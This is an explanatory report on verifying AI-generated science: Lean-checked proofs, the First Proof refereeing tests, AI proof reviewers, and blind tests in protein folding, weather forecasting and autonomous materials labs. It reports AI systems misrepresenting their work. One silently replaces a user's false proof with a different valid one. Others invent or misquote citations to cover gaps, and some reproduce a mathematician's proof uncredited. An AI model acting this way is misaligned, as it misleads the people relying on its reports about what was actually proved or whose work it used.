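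Very little doubt remains that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not all the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. Checking the proof took far less effort than producing it, which Alpöge and Claude had worked on for about six weeks.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. These conditions are separate from whether the proof is correct, and meeting them may require a paper that people can read.

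### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge did not publish a full written proof, so the verifiers only had to check that the statements matched. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result, and described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show why this does not imply that Lean checked the argument in the paper.

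Their simplest example uses the cubic from earlier. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof claims that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that this is at least zero because both factors are. The factorisation is wrong. The right-hand side multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the cubic is 1 there. The last step is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

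The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right multiplicities. Lean accepted the proof because the theorem is true, even though the user's argument does not prove the theorem. This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether their own argument works, since the supposed translation of that argument has passed a computer check.

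This is likely because of how these translations are usually produced. A model writes a Lean proof, runs the checker and revises the proof until the checker accepts it, and no step compares the result with the original argument. If the original is wrong, the model has to find a different proof to succeed. It may also use a different proof when the original is right. Given a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of basis, the model left out that step and used a more direct argument.

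Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a smooth fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the solution of an equation involving a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up. The lemma bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest estimates in the Lean code use derivatives up to order m + 5.

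The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because the two add up an infinite series differently. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation can magnify a wave roughly in proportion to its frequency, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. The paper has three left, so the terms shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³. This is enough, because in two dimensions such a series converges for any power above 2. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, so it needs one more derivative.

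The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more information about F. This probably matters little for the main theorem. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion without the sharper estimate.

The second, larger mismatch is in a step that bounds the effect of pressure, as part of showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an easier property of these operators and gets a different bound, which contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not. Perhaps this was easier for the model than formalising the cited theorem.

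Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. When the team pointed GPT-6 Astra to Lemma 8.6 and asked about discrepancies, the model described the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. AI systems may therefore be good at finding mismatches, but the Meta textbooks suggest that an AI system's failure to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

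According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. His team makes no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and two proofs can differ without either being wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever the paper contains.

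But the paper has less support than it seemed to. A mathematician who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean code for it and has to check the written proof of Lemma 8.6. The same problem will arise with the Riemann hypothesis as people write readable accounts of the proof. Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation, and the kernel that accepted 17 million lines of Lean did not check his prose.

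### Why no program can translate everything faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program.

They imagine a textbook with a long list of polynomial equations. The textbook's author picks one and defines n as the smallest whole number for which that equation has no solution in whole numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. If there isn't, the text refers to a number that does not exist, and they argue that it cannot be translated faithfully.

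For a particular n, a program can search for a solution and will stop if it finds one. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could therefore tell whether that n has a solution. But if every n has one, they would have to keep checking 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. The paper proves that, for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, even the ability to solve the halting problem would not be enough to settle every case. It also constructs harder and harder versions, without limit, by adding conditions to the definition of n.

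Letting a model keep trying until Lean accepts a translation doesn't help either. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n (x = n and y = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. The zeta function's value at 1 comes from the same convention, but there the definition excludes that point.

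The result rules out a method that works for every text. It does not prevent a person or an AI system from translating a particular text correctly, just as Turing's theorem does not prevent programmers from proving that a particular program halts. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains no hidden question of this kind. The result also applies only to a translator that always gives a definite answer, and a translator may instead answer "I don't know" in the hard cases.

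The paper's standard for a faithful translation is arguably also too strict. A person can translate "the present king of France is bald" into German without finding out whether France has a king. Similarly, an AI system could translate the textbook's remark as "if there is a smallest such n, then the identity holds", and leave someone else to check whether there is one. This would make the textbook's hidden assumption visible, which is arguably what a reader would want from a formal version.

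The theorem is therefore unlikely to explain most of the mistranslations that people meet. Meta's system failed on ordinary textbook statements, and GPT-6 Astra changed the proof about the cubic because it had to produce code that Lean would accept. Bastounis and colleagues advise checking written proofs as carefully as before, even when a Lean version accompanies them, and this advice does not depend on the theorem.

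### Specialists in Lean and specialists in the subject

Checking a Lean proof takes two kinds of knowledge. Lean specialists can tell whether the code compiles cleanly, which axioms it uses, whether separate kernels accept the proof and whether a definition hides a default value. Most of this requires no number theory, so the Lean community could respond to the Riemann proof within a day. People who know the subject are needed to judge whether the formal statement matches the real problem.

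The Navier–Stokes problem shows how hard it can be to judge whether a proof addresses the intended question. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the Clay prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The official description of the problem lets a solver add a smooth outside force to the fluid when showing that solutions break down. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November paper deals with a fluid with no outside force. A kernel can confirm a proof of either version, but only people who study fluids can judge whether the version with a force is the one they cared about.

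Some people can do both jobs. Nugent, for instance, had to know Mathlib and some algebraic geometry to see that Meta's system had only reproduced what was already there. Such people will be hardest to find for new subjects, where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions and an AI system has to write them along with the proof. A specialist might then have to read many pages of unfamiliar code before reaching the theorem. Developers can reduce this work by proving statements that other people have already written and examined, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis.

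## Expert refereeing of AI-written mathematics

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it does not check whether the proof is new, whether the author has credited the people whose ideas it uses, or whether a reader could learn anything from it. Mathematicians leave these questions to referees, the experts whom a journal's editor asks to read a paper before publication. Referees also have to check the proof itself when it has no formal version, which is still true of much AI-written mathematics.

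In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way. To assess a contribution, people also have to ask whether the result is new and how the authors obtained it, which takes a search of earlier work and some expert judgement.

### First Proof

First Proof is the main experiment on how referees judge AI-written proofs. It is run by university mathematicians and relies on their often proving small results months before publishing them. During those months, the mathematician who wrote the proof knows the answer, but an AI system cannot find it online.

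In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions of this kind and posted their own encrypted answers, each about five pages or shorter. Anyone could try the questions with any system for about a week. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set no formal grading scheme and said the questions were not yet a benchmark. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI first thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, then at least six, and that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work people had done.

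For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They collected problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and first tried them on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten problems in the final set. Each system then had one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to split up a problem and check the work.

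The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40, because a technical fault stopped one of them on one problem. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade them. Each solution had a random animal name in place of the system's name and went to two or three referees, who chose one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution with an error needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without showing the referee the correction.

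The editors then gave each solution a single verdict. They judged five essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12. These 17 counted as passes. Three others needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems that were absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

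A pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the solution. The organisers told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution at minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. The animal names hid which system had written each solution, but the referees knew that all of them were written by AI, so the test cannot show whether they would have treated a person's proof the same way.

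Some verdicts required judgement about what counts as an answer, which a kernel cannot provide. One problem was to find the values of *p* for which a weighted sum of independent random variables is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Each variable equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. The human authors had proved that this holds for all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by noticing a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old. A harness called ProofCouncil did not find this link but settled other values, including *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* from 6 upwards, which seems to be new. Neither solution covers every *p*. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

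### Three batches that do not add up

The third batch followed in October, with five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, passed seven. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none. The other two systems passed four and three.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
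| Who ran the systems | Anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | One of four ratings | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, with negative marks |
| Passes out of ten, by system | No official count | 6, 5, 5, 1 | 9, 7, 4, 3, 0 |

These results shouldn't be added together or read as a single trend, because the problems, the length limits, the systems and the meaning of a pass all changed. The October referees gave numerical scores, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the pass mark as 0.5. Because of negative marks, a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted nothing for five problems, so it could have passed five at most.

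First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if the problem it lost to the technical fault counts as solved, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best June score as "six or seven". OpenAI's model rose from five to seven, but a system that still had an even chance of solving each of the ten problems would score seven or more about 17% of the time. The systems very probably improved between June and October, but ten problems are too few to measure by how much.

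### Gaps at the hard steps

In June, referees repeatedly complained that the solutions were very detailed on routine steps and brief on the hardest ones. One solution explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Another, on a problem about matroids, covered easy material at length but the crucial step in only one vague paragraph, which appealed to insufficient standard arguments and cited irrelevant works.

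Invented or misquoted sources often filled gaps in the proofs. Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem about maps between four-dimensional rectangles. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution quoted a theorem from one of Guth's papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. A solution to a problem about random processes had a subtler error. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

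Errors of this kind make spot checks unreliable. If a proof has 40 steps and one of them is false, a reader who checks ten at random will miss the false one three times out of four. A reader who checks only the steps they can follow will do even worse, since the gap tends to be in the step that needs the most expertise. Referees found these gaps because they knew which part of the problem was hard and could go straight to it. Lean would also have exposed them, because its kernel does not accept a step without a proof, but somebody would first have had to formalise the argument.

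### Credit and novelty

Lean would not have helped with the most serious citation failures. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he posed a variant that nobody could settle by quoting his theorem. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. Another solution cited two older papers on the subject but omitted Schwartz's, and one referee found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" there.

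All three solutions passed because the mathematics was correct. The editors noted that they would have flagged such work for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. By October, citations had improved, but referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

A true theorem can also be wrongly presented as new if nobody has looked for earlier work. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the post. A proof checker would not have caught the error, because the error was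 in the claim that the problems had been unsolved. The theorems were true, and the published proofs may well have been correct.

The search itself was useful, since it turned up papers Bloom had missed. Literature search by a model also helped First Proof's organisers when they were choosing problems for the second batch. The model found a reference from which the answer to one candidate problem followed quickly, and the problem's author withdrew it.

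Referees cannot always settle who deserves credit by reading the papers. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach to the Navier–Stokes equations that he and Levent Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Two similar proofs could come from copying or from independent discovery, and somebody would need records of how each was made to tell which.

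### More proofs than referees

Refereeing is slow, and the supply of proofs has grown quickly. According to Scientific American, journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the largest single addition, 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An internal model had produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

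First Proof needed 30 referees for two days to grade 39 short solutions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take more than 1,100 days of expert time, even if they were as short as the test solutions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the release's 372 families of results for new mathematical methods. It found some new constructions, and adaptations that should have acknowledged their sources more closely. Its literature searches were incomplete, and it says its verdicts on novelty would benefit from expert refereeing.

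An AI reviewer could reduce this burden by removing bad proofs before experts see them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University built a tool called OSVerify to do this, described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They call the method one-sided because it treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, whereas passing an invalid one takes up some of an expert's time. They therefore set a low limit on the share of valid proofs the tool may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

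OSVerify first has a model look for possible errors in the whole solution and in each half and quarter of it. A model then judges each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats each judgement several times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any single error is judged serious often enough. The design assumes that assessing a proposed error is easier than finding one. In a test on First Proof solutions, the same model scored 0.90 when judging single proposed errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions, on a scale where chance scores 0.5.

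The saving for experts depends on how rare valid proofs are. Suppose a share *p* of the solutions is valid, and the tool rejects a share *f* of the valid ones and a share *r* of the invalid ones. For each valid proof that survives, experts then have to read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

solutions. On the First Proof solutions, with *f* limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones. Asking the same model for repeated verdicts on the whole solution and counting the votes rejected 36%. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were valid, experts would have to read about 670 to find 95 valid ones after voting, and about 470 after OSVerify.

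That is a worthwhile saving, but about four in five of the solutions that passed would still be wrong. A proof that passes such a tool is therefore worth sending to a referee, but still needs the referee's check. The test probably overstates how well both methods work, since Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions on which they measured performance. But they deliberately used weak models, and stronger ones might do much better.

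Nie and colleagues used their tool, OSVerify, with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. The tool found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed. The researchers report that human experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions remained valid after revision. Readers therefore learn of this confirmation from the people who built the tool. But anyone who knows the subject can examine a mistake once the tool has pointed it out, which makes these findings easier to check than a general verdict that a paper is sound.

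OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published, and their authors revised them, so the result doesn't show that AI-written papers are unusually bad. Finding something in every paper also doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms. The result does show that a correct theorem can come with a faulty written proof, and that a developer's own AI review can miss the faults. In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake.

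AI reviewers are less dependable when they approve a proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two separate model-based evaluations gave credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. The evaluations were right about the other four problems, which the system had solved. Reviewers built on similar models may share such errors, so a second approval can add less evidence than it seems to.

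### An attack that the designers accepted

Sometimes the people with the most to lose from a claim check it themselves. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (May 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, listed HAWK among nine schemes that the agency had advanced after 18 months of evaluation.

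On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers count key strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large organisation. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

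The designers knew the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for a flaw in the attack, so their withdrawal of the scheme is stronger evidence that the attack works than approval from a referee with nothing at stake, and much stronger than Anthropic's own account. It does not confirm every detail, because designers might withdraw a scheme once they see that an attack basically works, without checking exactly how much computation it needs. An attack is also easier to confirm than security, because one working attack shows that a scheme is weaker than its designers thought, while the 18 months of evaluation could show only that nobody had found one yet.

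### Results that nobody yet understands

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), who signed it, posted it on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but argue that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals. The companies use famous problems to measure their models, while mathematicians see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

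第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the declaration, explains the reasoning at more length. When mathematicians solve an important problem, they usually find a new method or concept along the way. They explain it in talks, discuss it and keep simplifying it, and it may eventually reach students in a textbook. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. The signatories fear that companies producing "true" or "false" verdicts ever faster will damage this process. Rushed announcements leave no time to pick out the new ideas or cite earlier work. Students could suffer too, because they learn to do research by working on problems.

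More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Tao's signature was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. At least one Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, publicly declined to sign.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains replies by two other mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, and later accepted proofs that relied on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to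 thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. Nguyen sees building on a machine-checked proof as a continuation of this practice, and thinks it may take many people to work out what can be learned from such a proof.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, agrees with what the declaration says about understanding but thinks it is too easy on mathematicians. Universities and journals have rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing what these institutions asked for.

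Nguyen is right about the history, but his examples don't fully support his conclusion. No single person understands all of the classification, but specialists wrote each part and understood it at the time, so someone could answer questions about any given step. He also compares mathematics to navigation, where people now use satellite positioning without any expertise. But engineers understand how those satellites work, whereas at first no one might understand even the main idea of a 17-million-line proof.

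There is some evidence that AI systems also approach proofs differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results the proofs relied on. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as closely as they resembled human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on statements with more complex proofs. An unfamiliar approach may contain a new idea. In June, ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes with a different method from the human solution, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. But another solution that the referees accepted as correct followed the human strategy with, in one referee's words, "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

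Whether a checked but unexplained result counts as validated depends on what people claim about it. A faithful formal statement and a proof that several kernels accept are enough to support the claim that a theorem is true, and a mathematician may use the theorem without knowing why it holds. Heidari and Mohseni's proposal to record some treatments as verified but not yet understood would suit such theorems well. But a kernel's acceptance does not support a developer's further claim that the result is new or that it advances the field. The signatories are mostly concerned with whether results advance the field, so pointing out that the proofs are correct does not answer them.

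Referees check a proof in ordinary prose by following it, so they cannot check it first and understand it later. In June, one referee found no technical fault in a solution to a problem about lattices, but warned that its unmotivated arguments made it quite difficult to check line by line. That solution was at most 12 pages long, and three experts read it. A long manuscript with no formal version may be correct, but until someone has followed it, the developer's record with similar manuscripts is almost the only reason other mathematicians have to rely on it.

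## Testing AI claims against measurements

A biologist who doubts an AI system's prediction of a protein's shape can measure the protein, even if nobody understands how the system made the prediction. By contrast, a mathematician can check a long proof written in ordinary prose only by following it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of empirical science, the final test has to be experiments, controls and replications. Otherwise, AI systems can produce plausible findings faster than anyone tests them.

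A comparison with measurements is most convincing as a blind test, in which the system and its developer have no access to the answers beforehand. If they do, a high score may show only that the system has memorised the answers. Testers also have to choose the scoring method in advance, since a developer with 20 scores to choose from will often find one on which its system wins. People with no stake in the result should do the scoring, and the test cases should resemble those users will bring.

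### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists used to test prediction programs on proteins whose shapes were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this risks tilting the predictions toward the known results, even when researchers take care. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids the problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* sets out how it works:

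1. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure pass the information to the organisers before releasing it publicly.
2. The organisers publish the sequence of amino acids, but not the structure.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures, typically within three weeks.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure, using standard scores and without knowing who made which prediction.
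5. The assessors rank the groups, and describe which methods worked and where the field still falls short.

The main score is the GDT_TS. It is the average of the percentages of the protein's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are one or two ångströms apart.) If 60% of the atoms were within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score would be 84. A prediction therefore gets some credit for the right overall fold and more for the right details.

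Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares several leading methods on a related scale, the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, and the next best method in the comparison averaged 0.74. On the 23 targets that resembled no known structure, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61. These results are unusually strong evidence of an AI system's reliability, because AlphaFold2 could not have looked up the answers and DeepMind chose neither the proteins nor the assessors.

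CASP only partly meets the condition that test cases resemble the cases a system is used on. Its organisers pick hard targets, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a recently measured structure chosen at random would on average be easier to predict, so in this respect the contest understates how well the systems do. But every target is a protein that some laboratory managed to measure, which probably leaves out many that move too much to have a single clear shape. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures, most of them for proteins that nobody has measured.

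*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares AlphaFold2's predictions with data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. For T1027, a 2020 target protein that moves a great deal, AlphaFold2's model fitted the data less well than the laboratory's own structure did. For two other targets, its models fitted as well or better. In one case, researchers used the prediction to guide a reanalysis of the raw data and produced a revised structure that did better on other measures of quality. The laboratory structure used to judge a prediction is therefore partly an interpretation too, and the prediction can expose a mistake in it.

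Hard cases remain difficult for later systems. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, reports that AlphaFold3 ranked above AlphaFold2 on the easier targets of the 2024 contest but not on the harder ones. The early contests tested whether prediction was useful at all, but according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, assessors now mostly ask how close it is to making experiments unnecessary. If laboratories stopped measuring new proteins, the contest would run out of unpublished structures to test predictions against.

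Many scientists already take AlphaFold's structures from the database without measuring them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* gives the example of drug discovery, where a team may use a predicted protein shape to design candidate molecules and then test the best ones in the laboratory. If a molecule fails, the predicted shape may have been wrong, but many other things could have caused the failure, and the team has little reason to find out which one did.

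### Tomorrow's weather

Weather forecasts are tested blind every day without an organised contest, because nobody knows the outcome when they are issued. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) archives each forecast when it issues it, then compares it with readings from weather balloons, ground stations and other instruments. National centres calculate many of the same scores by agreed rules, so a forecaster cannot easily choose the most favourable one afterwards. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. ECMWF evaluated its own model, but anyone with the forecasts and the observations can repeat the calculations.

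A common score for forecasts is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. It can reward forecasts that avoid extremes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 30 metres per second, or to miss it, leaving winds of 10. A forecaster who always predicts 20 is wrong by 10 every time and scores 10. One who predicts either 30 or 10, and is right half the time, is wrong by 20 the other half and scores about 14. The first forecaster gets the better, lower score but never warns of a storm. Developers have trained many AI weather models to minimise this kind of error, which pushes the models toward predicting intermediate values too.

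In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested forecasts only on record-breaking weather. They compared ECMWF's physics-based forecast with versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, that had beaten physics-based forecasts on ordinary scores. For record heat, cold and wind, the AI models made larger errors at nearly all lead times, and they underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. A record is by definition outside the range of a model's training data. Newer models may do better, but record-breaking days are so rare that an average over all days would hardly show whether they do.

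### The A-Lab's new compounds

In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of each product.

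A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks helps identify the crystal. Two machine-learning models identified the compounds in each pattern. A program then checked the results by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target compound made up half of the product or less, another program proposed a new recipe.

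Every claim therefore came with a measurement, but AI and other software had interpreted it. Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop of Princeton University saw his posts and suggested a fuller analysis. They and their colleagues published it in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 36 products the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them.

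| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern too badly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The most common error is treating a disordered crystal as an ordered one. The database describes each compound as if every element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals two similar elements share the same positions at random. Chemists may have known about the disordered version for decades, so anyone who claims to have made the ordered version needs evidence that the atoms are in order.

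One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the magnesium and nickel were in order, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit points the same way. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's product. In a random mixture, the size changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so the share of nickel should be about

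(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

That is close to the formula's ratio of one part nickel to three parts magnesium. The product was almost certainly an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

For some of the other compounds, the X-ray measurement could not have shown whether the prediction was right. Five were relatives of the pigment Naples Yellow. The prediction for one of them put tin and antimony in separate positions. These elements have almost the same number of electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish them, and the ordered structure gives nearly the same pattern as one with the two elements mixed at random. A good fit was therefore no evidence for the ordered structure. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, though they had to reconstruct its data from published graphs and did not claim that their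 own fits were definitive.

The Berkeley team has since corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive.

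The corrected figure of 36 is compatible with the conclusion that none of the compounds was new. The amended paper counts a product as a success even if its atoms are partly disordered, so the A-Lab's successes can include compounds that chemists already knew. The two teams disagree about how well some of the patterns fit. The robots worked, but the original claim failed because of how the software and the team interpreted the patterns and what they counted as new. Chemists who knew crystallography and the older literature found these problems.

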